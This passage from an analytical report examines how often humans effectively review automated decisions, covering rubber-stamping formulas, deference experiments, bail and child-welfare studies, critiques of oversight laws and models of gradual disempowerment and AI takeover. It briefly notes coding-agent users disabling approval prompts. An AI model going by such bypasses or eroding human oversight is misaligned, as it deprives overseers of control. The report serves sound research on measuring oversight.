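The firms in the British survey were answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to describe agents as closely controlled, so the 2% with broad autonomy may be too low. Participation was also voluntary, as Berchem (2026) notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. Firms with a dedicated AI team probably found the long version of the survey easier to complete, so the 80% with agents may be too high for the sector.

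Respondents may also not know the answer. Only 24% of the firms said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. The person filling in the form may also not know how the firm's own developers have set up their tools. Coding and office productivity agents were the most widely deployed types in the survey. If a bank's programmers behave like other Claude Code users, some of them switch off the approval prompts, and the bank could still honestly report that it has no broadly autonomous agents. But banks can lock these settings, so their programmers may have less freedom than most.

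Anthropic has a commercial interest in what it publishes because it sells the agent, and it released the 97% approval rate in a post explaining why users should see fewer prompts. The rate is probably accurate, since the company can count clicks exactly. But Anthropic chose which counts to publish, and outsiders can't see the rest. It says it plans to have independent evaluators check its research metrics.

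Logs from a coding agent are also weak evidence about other kinds of work. Developers can usually undo a bad edit, and automatic tests catch many mistakes before they cause harm, but neither safeguard exists for a wrongly refused insurance claim. Anthropic's own study found that agents were concentrated in software development and still rare elsewhere.

Most companies are very unlike an AI laboratory. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Executives would use AI less than programmers in any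 company, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between firms. Even so, Anthropic's 26% is a worse guide to an ordinary employer than Upstart's 91% is to an ordinary bank, which at least makes the same kind of decision as Upstart.

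## Experiments and field studies on what human reviewers do

Every data series so far counts a decision as reviewed if a person signed it off. Researchers have tried to find out how often that person changes anything or would notice a mistake. They have planted wrong advice in experiments and studied how often judges, police and child welfare staff depart from software recommendations. People often follow bad advice, but some groups of reviewers catch errors, and working conditions seem to explain a good part of the difference.

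### Correcting for rubber-stamping

Turning round the earlier formula for effective review gives *U*, the share of decisions without it. If *a* is the automated share and *r* the share of nominal reviews that are rubber-stamped, then

$$U = a + (1 - a)\,r$$

In the earlier example of a bank, *a* is 40% and *r* is 50%, so *U* is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. The last row of this table adds a case in which software takes over some of the clerks' work:

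| | *a* | *r* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Clerks' caseloads double and they read fewer files | 40% | 75% | 85% |
| Instead, software takes over 20 in every 100 applications, all previously rubber-stamped | 60% | 25% | 70% |

Doubling caseloads raises *U* but leaves *a* unchanged. If software takes over only the cases that clerks were approving without checking, *a* rises by 20 points, but applicants are no worse off. A series for *a* alone would therefore be misleading in both cases.

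The correction matters most where *a* is low. If software decides 90% of cases alone, rubber-stamping all the rest adds only ten percentage points to *U*. Where the law requires a person to sign every decision, *a* is zero and *U* equals *r*. For the formula to be exact, *r* must also include decisions that reviewers think about but have no power to change.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually measure deference by giving people advice that is deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The suggested rating was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers got about 80% of cases right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers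 got 82% and 46% right.

These results allow a rough estimate of *r*. Suppose a reader copies the suggestion in a share *r* of cases and ignores it in the rest, getting a share *c* of those right. The reader is then right in *r* + (1 − *r*)*c* of cases with good advice and (1 − *r*)*c* with bad advice, so the difference in accuracy is *r*. By this method, the inexperienced radiologists copied about 60% of the suggestions and the very experienced ones about 37%. These figures probably overstate rubber-stamping in the strict sense, because a suggestion can also sway a reader who examines the image carefully.

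The problem may not be specific to AI. The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate whichever label it carried.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task closer to routine office work. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. A reviewer who catches most typing errors may still miss most errors that require understanding the rules.

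Participants who had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also made fewer false corrections, so their accuracy hardly changed. Many offices create the same disincentive by requiring staff to give a written reason only when they disagree with the software. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though at £0.75 it was small.

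To study racial bias in hiring advice, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 Americans four minutes to choose three of five job applicants. Two white and two non-white applicants were qualified, with work histories of similar quality, and the fifth was unqualified. Without advice, participants favoured the two groups about equally. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When the AI's bias was milder, at levels the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations.

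Because the four qualified applicants were about equally good, following the AI never meant choosing a clearly worse one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people accept plainly wrong advice, but better evidence that checking cases one at a time doesn't stop a bias that shows up mainly across many cases. Scepticism also did little to protect participants from the bias. Even among those who called the advice poor, the preference for white applicants in high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white applicants.

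### Professionals and a biased system

The participants in those two studies were not doing their own jobs. The Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues).

Members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict how each person had done. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version left both out. Each professional chose one person from each of 12 pairs as an employee or borrower, with advice from one version or no advice. They earned more if a person they chose had performed well.

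The professionals followed both versions equally, even though the researchers had warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair version removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic version turned the preference for women into discrimination against them and led to discrimination against Italians.

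The reviewers overrode the software very often. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and found that people overrode the software partly to suit their own preferences. The reviewers still let the bias through, so frequent overrides do not prove that review is effective. Most of them would have earned more by following either version of the software every time.

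### Doctors and language models

Trials with doctors suggest another difficulty: the reviewer may add little to a good system. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues had a similar result, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

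If the model alone does as well as the human and model together, approving its output without checking it reduces accuracy little on average. The lack of checking matters when the model makes systematic errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't prevent this.

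It isn't clear how well laboratory results predict behaviour at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice despite signs that it is wrong, and four that found none. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The radiologists are an exception, since they showed the bias despite being experts reading mammograms, though no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

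Reliance on AI advice also varies within a profession. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, time pressure increased the influence of the advice and professional experience reduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An organization could therefore raise *r* by giving each reviewer more cases, without changing the software.

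### When call workers caught the errors

The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. The software marks the riskiest cases as "mandatory" investigations, which a worker can decline only with a supervisor's approval. After the launch, a technical fault fed wrong data into the model, and some families received scores that were too high or too low. This created a natural experiment, since researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in real cases.

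*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with recalculated scores. Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked that way because of the scoring fault.

Call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest. The call workers had evidently recognised real risk that the displayed scores understated.

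De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to judge cases before the score existed, which newer staff won't have done. The tool gave no explanation for its scores, so workers had no summary to read instead of the records.

The result is limited because most of the errors were small and workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked families, although what callers said may have justified some of those visits. Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with the view that people stop using their own judgment when they are given a score.

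### Judges who override

American bail judges also often disagree with software, but mostly with worse results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where software recommends whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Judges rejected 18% of its recommendations, including 12% of those to release and over half of those to detain.

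The judges' accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The city assigns cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release defendants whom others would have detained. Angelova and colleagues used those differences to estimate the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge with the software at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate.

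Judges' overrides of the software raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When judges overrode the software, 90% of them made worse decisions than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The remaining 10% made better decisions than the software would have, apparently by making better use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances.

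The good and bad judges overrode the software at similar rates, so the override rate couldn't be used to tell them apart. The rate also depends on the mix of recommendations. Recommendations to detain made up about 16% of cases. If that share doubled, the overall override rate would rise from 18% to at least 24%, even if every judge behaved as before.

Judges can follow software recommendations for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a competitive election, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to their usual behavior afterward. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Albright found that recommendations for leniency in Kentucky raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges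 could expect less blame if a released defendant reoffended.

*Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the risk tool used in US immigration detention stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often after the change, although they should have rejected far more of its recommendations if they had been judging each case independently. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers who chose release.

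Results are also mixed outside the courts and detention. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations hired worse employees. The trade-credit lenders described earlier did better when they could adjust the software's assessments, probably because, like Allegheny's workers, they had information the model lacked.

### What a low override rate can mean

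Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Officers can overrule its score but accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Critics cited in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* suggest that police have handed these decisions to an algorithm. A chief inspector told the BBC that the calculation is usually adequate, and a criminologist quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* ranks it among the best tools available.

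The 95% figure is consistent with either view. Let *q* be the share of cases the software gets wrong and *r* the share that officers don't properly examine. If officers catch every error in the cases they do examine and change nothing else, the override rate is (1 − *r*)*q*. This rate is 5% if the software errs in 5% of cases and officers examine every case, but also if it errs in 25% of cases and they examine only one case in five. Officers catch every error in the first situation, but in the second, one woman in five gets a wrong score that nobody corrects.

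The Spanish government says that about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those rated at low risk, have reported further harm. The tool misses cases, but some of that violence may have been unforeseeable, and a careful officer might have missed it too.

Planting errors is the most direct way to tell a good system from an inattentive reviewer. Suppose a bank adds 100 applications with wrong recommendations to its clerks' queue, and the clerks catch 45. Other clerks, who see the same files without recommendations, get 90 right. If a rubber-stamping clerk catches nothing and an attentive one does as well as the clerks who saw no recommendations, then *r* is 1 − 45/90, or 50%. With only 100 planted files, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

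The planted errors must resemble the software's real mistakes. In the emissions experiment, a test that used only swapped digits would have made reviewers look far more vigilant than one that used misapplied rules. The bank must also plant errors sparingly, or clerks will become more careful than usual. It must remove each error before it affects a real applicant.

**Time per case** is easier to collect but less informative. If clerks approve 30% of files faster than anyone could read them, *r* is at least 30%. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, which is too short for proper review in almost every case. But spending longer doesn't prove that a reviewer paid attention. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged the AI's figure correctly.

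**Blind re-review** means giving a sample of finished cases to a second person who sees neither the software's recommendation nor the original decision. Say a bank's clerks overrode 2% of recommendations, but blind reviewers disagree with the software in 15% of the same cases. The gap could come from rubber-stamping or from ordinary disagreement between people. To tell which, the bank needs two blind reviewers for each file. If the two differ in 14% of cases, the 15% is mostly ordinary disagreement. If they differ in only 3%, the original clerks probably approved many recommendations they would not have reached on their own.

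### Green's critique of human oversight rules

Laws increasingly allow governments to use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion, and others call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them are based on the assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the great majority of the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably.

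Part of the explanation is that checking an algorithm's predictions is difficult. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations of the algorithm's output can increase people's trust in bad advice.

Green also argues that rules requiring human review do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it wouldn't trust to act alone, promise that an official will check the results, and blame the official when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work.

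Green also objects to guidance that treats frequent agreement with software as a sign that review isn't real. Such guidance gives officials a reason to override the software more often, and most of their overrides may be mistakes. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs frequent correction. The later bail study supports Green's objection, since requiring most of those judges to disagree with the software more often would probably have led to worse decisions.

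### The case for better-designed review

Defenders of human oversight mostly accept that it often fails and ask what makes it work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the concern that oversight may merely legitimize imperfect systems, then looks for conditions in the software, the person and the workplace that help or hinder it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for overseers from this line of work: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job properly, and intentions that fit their role.

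These requirements explain many of the results above. Allegheny's workers had power and information. The Dutch officials who checked families' childcare benefits had little information about why the model had selected a file. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could choose freely, but some favoured the kind of applicant they preferred. The Amsterdam court that ruled against Uber applied a similar standard when it asked what the company's reviewers actually knew and did.

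Green accepts that asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion can improve the result, and cites the Allegheny study as a case where staff corrected many errors. The disagreement is over how often such conditions will exist in practice. On the present evidence, Green's pessimism seems justified for reviewers who have little time and see little beyond the software's output, but too sweeping for experienced staff with their own sources of information.

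Better design addresses only part of Green's argument. If a city shouldn't use facial recognition on its residents at all, carefully checking each match only makes the practice harder to oppose. The defenders' requirements mostly concern whether a reviewer can prevent harm in individual cases, not whether an agency should have adopted the system.

The two sides have similar views on evidence, though. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that organizations need ways to evaluate whether their oversight works. Green would go further and bar agencies from using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions until they had published evidence that the proposed review works and the public had approved the plan. Such a rule would push agencies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, a figure that none of the four government registers described earlier collects.

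## Estimating how fast human review is declining

Only a few organizations and industries have published comparable figures for the automated share several years apart. These are enough to estimate rough rates of change and compare them with what theory predicts. The rates vary widely. Each year, the share of cases that people handle fell by about 8% at one insurer and by more than half at TikTok.

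### What the models predict

Models of competitive delegation start from the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that rivals displace organizations that keep people involved. The full version of their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), applies this argument to companies with strict human oversight. *Adopt or Be Undercut* (2026) makes a similar case about listed firms. It argues that directors have a duty to run a company efficiently, that competitors' costs become the benchmark once they have cut them with AI, and that firms that don't adopt AI eventually exit.

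Neither argument gives a speed. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, have an equation that does, although they wrote it for a person learning a skill, not for a firm. If *p* is the share of tasks a person delegates to AI, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p\,(1-p)\, G$$

Here *G* is how much better the AI performs than the person, and *κ* is how quickly the person responds to the difference. The same equation describes a market with two kinds of firm, if *p* is the automated firms' share of business and each kind grows in proportion to its profits. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is small when almost nobody or almost everybody has delegated. If *G* is constant, delegation therefore follows an S-shaped curve, and the human-reviewed share falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

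The equation doesn't predict which decisions will lose human review first, but costs suggest it will be those where cases are numerous and mistakes are inexpensive. Building an automated system costs roughly the same whether it handles a thousand cases or a million. American health insurers saved $3 on each claim that software settled, so a system costing $600,000 a year would break even at 200,000 claims a year. Mistakes raise that threshold, and they cost far more on a mortgage than on an X-ray.

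Reversals should be rare, partly because people lose the skill to take the work back. In Huang and Vishnoi's full model, skill decays as delegation grows, which widens *G* and speeds up further delegation. The model has two stable outcomes, in which a person is either skilled and delegates nothing or unskilled and delegates everything. At the default settings, someone as skilled as the AI ends up delegating everything if they initially delegate more than a third of their tasks, and nothing if they initially delegate less. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1, the threshold for an equally skilled person drops to 11%.

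Firms may also stop learning about the alternatives. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models companies that let AI choose their strategy. The AI's forecasts become accurate for the choices these companies make, so their results give them little reason to reconsider options they no longer try.

*When Task Structure Is Ignored* describes a rival model in which the decline reverses. Firms under pressure to show progress delegate work faster than they learn to specify and monitor it, and risk builds up until management tightens control. Under this model, the share of decisions reviewed by humans would fall, jump back up and perhaps fall again.

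### RAND's model of who can decide

A person can take part in a decision and still have little influence on the outcome. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the think tank RAND, measures this influence using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose agreement settles the decision regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

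They propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A loan committee with officers A, B and C shows how the last two work. S is software that replaces officer C and later takes over completely:

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Size | Places held by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three officers, majority vote | AB, AC, BC | 2 | 6 of 6 |
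| Software replaces C, majority vote | AB, AS, BS | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Software decides alone | S | 1 | 0 of 1 |

In the second row, a person leaves the deciding group and an AI joins it. These are two of the three ways Moon and Boudreaux think people lose agency. The third is *agenda control*, where AI shapes the options people see. If software picks 20 of 500 job applicants and a manager freely chooses among the 20, the manager is the only minimal coalition for that choice. The measure would miss the software's influence unless someone treated the shortlist as a separate decision.

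The model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. One human dictator would also fit that description, so a coalition's size means little unless we also know whether its members are human. Moon and Boudreaux advise governments and organizations to track over time how many humans are among the members whose consent is needed. They also suggest considering a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and they want organizations to check whether they could still return decisions to people.

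Unlike the automated share, these measures would detect a bank letting software choose its loan cut-off, because the coalition that sets the cut-off would change from human to machine. But they can still overstate human involvement when review is nominal. When a clerk must confirm each refusal, the clerk's consent is formally necessary, so the coalition looks half human even if the clerk never opens a file.

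In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux also suggests tracking simpler trends: how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of tasks a single AI handles. The last two seem more useful than the override rate, since the good and bad bail judges overrode software about equally often.

### Turning shares into yearly rates

Percentage points are a poor measure of the speed of change when the automated share is near 0% or 100%. A rise in automation from 50% to 51% removes one in 50 of the cases people handle, while a rise from 98% to 99% removes half of them. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the amount of automation but barely changes the number of cases people handle.

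One alternative is the proportional fall in the human-handled share. If that share goes from *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>2</sub> in *n* years, the yearly fall is

$$1 - \left(\frac{h_2}{h_1}\right)^{1/n}$$

People handled 63% of health insurance claims in 2002, 25% in 2009 and 21% in 2011, according to AHIP figures reported in Managed Healthcare Executive. The share fell by about 12% a year from 2002 to 2009 and about 8% a year from 2009 to 2011.

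The other measure uses *odds*, the number of automated cases for each case that people handle. For health claims, the odds were 0.59 in 2002, 3 in 2009 and 3.76 in 2011. Taking the natural logarithm gives the *log-odds*, and the yearly change is

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\left(\ln\frac{a_2}{1-a_2} - \ln\frac{a_1}{1-a_1}\right)$$

where *a* is the automated share. For health claims, *g* was 0.23 a year between 2002 and 2009 and 0.11 a year after that. In other words, the odds grew by 26% a year and then by 12%. The second figure depends on only four percentage points of change, and rounding alone means it could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.14. That is still clearly slower than before.

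In log-odds, an S-curve that follows the delegation equation with a constant *G* becomes a straight line. Its slope *g* equals *κG*, the strength of the pressure to delegate. The human share falls at a proportional rate of about *g* × *a*, where *a* is the automated share. If *g* is 0.2, the human share falls by about 2% a year when automation is at 10% and by about 18% a year when it is at 90%. The fall in human review can therefore accelerate even if the pressure on organizations hasn't increased.

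The two measures can show different trends. For Swedish parental benefit, the share of decisions made by officials fell by about 9% a year from 2014 to 2019 and has fallen by about 8% a year since, which looks steady. But growth in the log-odds of a decision being made without an official slowed from 0.24 a year to about 0.13. The percentage decline is better for estimating how much human review people are losing, and the log-odds are better for testing the models.

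### The best series in each sector

The grades in the table run from A to D. An A, which no series received, would require a count of all decisions of one kind, under one definition, with outside checks on whether people really reviewed them. B means a nearly complete count from official records with small breaks. C means a count of decisions that is missing outcomes, or whose definition or coverage may have changed. D means the source counts firms or people instead of decisions.

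| Sector and series | Unit | First value | Last value | Yearly fall in human share | Yearly log-odds growth | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms: TikTok, worldwide | Removed videos | 42% (2022) | 97% (2026) | 54% | 1.0 | C |
| Consumer loans: Upstart | Funded loans | 69% (2021) | 91% (2026) | 22% | 0.31 | C |
| Health insurance: AHIP | Claims | 37% (2002) | 79% (2011) | 11% | 0.21 | C |
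| Other insurance: Lemonade | Claims | about 33% (2020) | 55% (2025) | 8% | 0.18 | C |
| Government: Swedish parental benefit | Decisions, later applications | 28% (2014) | 74% (about 2025) | 9% | 0.18 | B |
| Hiring: Resume Genius | Managers who screen with AI | 35% (2025) | 58% (2026) | | | D |
| Work: JRC, Germany | Workers with automatically allocated shifts | over 10% (2021–22) | 23% (2024–25) | | | D |
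| AI agents: Bank of England | Firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% (2026) | | | | D |

The last three rows have no rates because they track the growing use of a tool, which doesn't show that human review fell. The table omits mortgages because an underwriter signs nearly all of them and the public data don't record what the underwriter did.

The five computed rates are too different to average because they cover different years and kinds of decision, and the mean would depend mostly on whether it included TikTok. TikTok's rate also depends on which data series is used. In the EU database, its fully automated share fell from 92% to 91% in two years, a rate of about zero.

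### Which way the errors push

A constant error affects the estimated rate of decline less than the estimated level of human review. If a source always misses half of the cases people handle, the human share it reports is roughly half the true share at both the start and end of the period, but the proportional fall is nearly the same. An error that grows or shrinks over time distorts the rate more.

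Firms that publish their automated share tend to be proud of it, so while their automation is rising, their growth rates probably overstate how fast the rest of the sector is automating. The bias can later reverse. Upstart's automated share has been flat since 2024, but slower lenders may still be catching up. A company can also stop publishing when its figure becomes less flattering, which would remove slow periods from the record.

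Changes in definition can make the decline in human review look faster or slower than it is. Upstart's narrower wording of what counts as human involvement would make it look faster, as would any relabelling at TikTok. In EU-OSHA's worker survey, new wording probably contributed to an apparent decline in automation.

Several of these declines look faster than any decline in human review of comparable cases, because the mix of cases shifted toward types that people review less often. For example, American doctors switched from paper claims to electronic ones, and Lemonade started insuring pets. At Upstart, growth in home and car loans has had the opposite effect since 2024.

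Leaving out refusals can distort the estimated rate of decline, depending on who makes them. Upstart's human share of funded loans fell from 31% to 9%, or 22% a year. If funded loans were a fifth of all requests and software settled the rest, the human share of all requests would have fallen from 6.2% to 1.8%, which is far fewer percentage points but the same 22% a year. If a different lender had the same figures for approvals, but people decided all its refusals and these made up a fifth of its decisions, its overall human share would have fallen from 45% to 27%, or about 10% a year. A series based only on approvals would then show more than twice the true rate of decline.

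Counting rubber-stamped decisions as reviewed hides any decline in how carefully people review. If the rubber-stamped share of reviews stays constant, the proportional rate of decline is unaffected. But if the recorded human share falls from 40% to 20% in five years while the rubber-stamped share of reviews rises from a quarter to half, recorded review falls by 13% a year and effective review by 20%. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon that makes such a rise plausible. The more reliable an AI system becomes, the harder and more expensive it is to motivate people to oversee it, because failures are rare and unpredictable. The recorded figures could instead overstate the decline in effective review if software takes over only the cases that reviewers were already rubber-stamping.

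The published rates probably overstate how fast ordinary organizations are removing human reviewers, but they may well understate how fast the remaining reviewers are losing the time or motivation to check decisions properly.

### How the predictions hold up

Automation is higher at the end than at the start in all five series with a computed rate, which fits the models. The shape of the increase is much less clear.

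Upstart's series looks more like a step than an S-curve. Its share stayed close to 70% from 2019 to 2021 (the company's prospectus reports about 70% for September 2020), then jumped to 89% by the end of 2023 and levelled off. TikTok's share barely moved between spring and late 2025, then rose ten points in one quarter. A single organization's share probably moves in steps, when the organization installs a new system or changes a policy. The smooth curve is a prediction about many organizations together, and only the AHIP series covers a whole industry.

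A constant pressure to delegate could produce AHIP's slowdown from 0.23 to 0.11 a year if the S-curve levels off below 100%. A curve with a ceiling of about 83.5% passes through all three of AHIP's readings. That ceiling is close to the 84% of electronic claims that software appears to have settled in 2011, which is roughly where automation would have stopped if every claim had arrived electronically and the rules hadn't improved. But the close fit doesn't test this explanation, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit most sets of three points.

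The prediction that numerous, low-value cases are automated first fits the evidence better. In Sweden, software decides about 99% of dental support cases, while officials still decide whether a person's disability qualifies them for personal assistance. Upstart automates most personal loans but only about a quarter of home loans. Its small-dollar loans are an exception, since they were less automated than its loans as a whole in 2023.

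Sweden's social insurance agency has no rivals, which also raises a harder problem for the competitive models. Its automation of parental benefit still grew by 0.24 a year in the first five years, almost exactly the rate at which American insurers automated claims between 2002 and 2009. Saving staff time seems to have been enough reason to automate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, likewise describes a simulated group facing a shared risk in which delegating to a ready-made agent was the most beneficial choice in the long run, and this did not depend on firms undercutting each other. Competition may still speed up automation, but a falling human share is not by itself evidence of competition.

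Firms' market shares would provide better evidence. If competitors are displacing firms that keep human review, part of the decline in review should come from business moving to more automated firms. The only platform data that allow a rough check suggest the opposite. TikTok, the most automated of the eight large social platforms in the EU database, filed a smaller share of the eight platforms' combined statements in 2025 than in 2023. However, the number of statements a platform files is a poor measure of its market share.

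None of the five series shows a sustained reversal, but the table leaves out some cases of reversal. YouTube brought reviewers back in 2020 after wrongful removals rose. Australia stopped raising welfare debts based on averaged income alone, and the Dutch benefits office dropped its fraud model. These reversals followed visible mistakes and public pressure, much as *When Task Structure Is Ignored* would predict. The competitive models are consistent with a few such reversals, but not with many lasting ones.

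Several findings would count against the competitive models:

- Firms that keep effective review hold their market share for years against cheaper automated rivals.
- Human review stops falling well above zero and stays there, even as software becomes cheaper and more accurate than the people doing the remaining work.
- Firms bring reviewers back without a scandal or a new law, and then do well.
- Monopolies and public agencies automate as fast as competitive industries once the kind of case is held constant.

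Upstart's remaining 9% could become evidence for the second of these, but the plateau is still short, and software may not yet be better at the cases that remain. A plateau in which people keep nearly all the decisions would be weaker evidence, because Huang and Vishnoi's model allows that outcome from the start.

### What a better series would need

A regulator could build a much better series from a fixed panel of organizations. It would choose them from its own register instead of asking for volunteers, and keep records of those that close or merge. Every quarter, each organization would report on the same kinds of decision, counting approvals and refusals separately and stating how many of each a person had examined before they took effect. If a definition changed, the organizations would report under both the old and new versions for a year.

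A fixed panel with fixed weights misses competitive displacement because it excludes changes caused by business shifting between organizations. The regulator would therefore need to publish the change within organizations alongside the change from shifting business, and count exits separately.

It should also publish one figure that counts every decision equally and another that weights decisions by their stakes. Suppose a panel makes a million decisions to delete comments, 95% of them automated, and 10,000 decisions to refuse mortgages, 5% of them automated. The automated share is 94% if every decision counts equally, but 13% if one refused mortgage counts as much as 1,000 deleted comments. For loans and insurance claims, the amount of money is a reasonable weight. There is no obvious way to weigh a rejected job application against a suspended courier's account, so the weights should be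 public and readers should be able to change them.

Auditing the reviews would be the most expensive part. Inspectors would draw a random sample of decisions recorded as reviewed, then use access logs, blind re-review and planted errors to estimate how many reviews were effective. A sample of about 400 files would give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. Detecting a five-point change between two years would take about 800 files a year, which is a lot of work for one small lender but manageable for a sector. The same inspections could collect some of the information RAND proposes collecting, including who sets the cut-offs and shortlists, and how many staff could still decide a case without the software.

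*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard that collects indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and government, along with news on gradual disempowerment. It is useful for following the general trend. But for most sectors nobody compiles the share of decisions that humans review, so the dashboard can't report it for them, and the share can't be calculated by adding up indicators of AI use.

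RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls *agency audits*, which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. The audits could identify a possible problem before an organization adopts the model, but finding out whether the problem then occurred would require repeated measurements inside the same organizations.

The EU database is the closest to a working panel. Maynard's query tool covers the 60 largest filers, which account for about 99.97% of all statements, so anyone can already track each platform in that fixed group over time. To measure human review with this data, the European Commission would have to define "partially automated" and send someone to check the logs.
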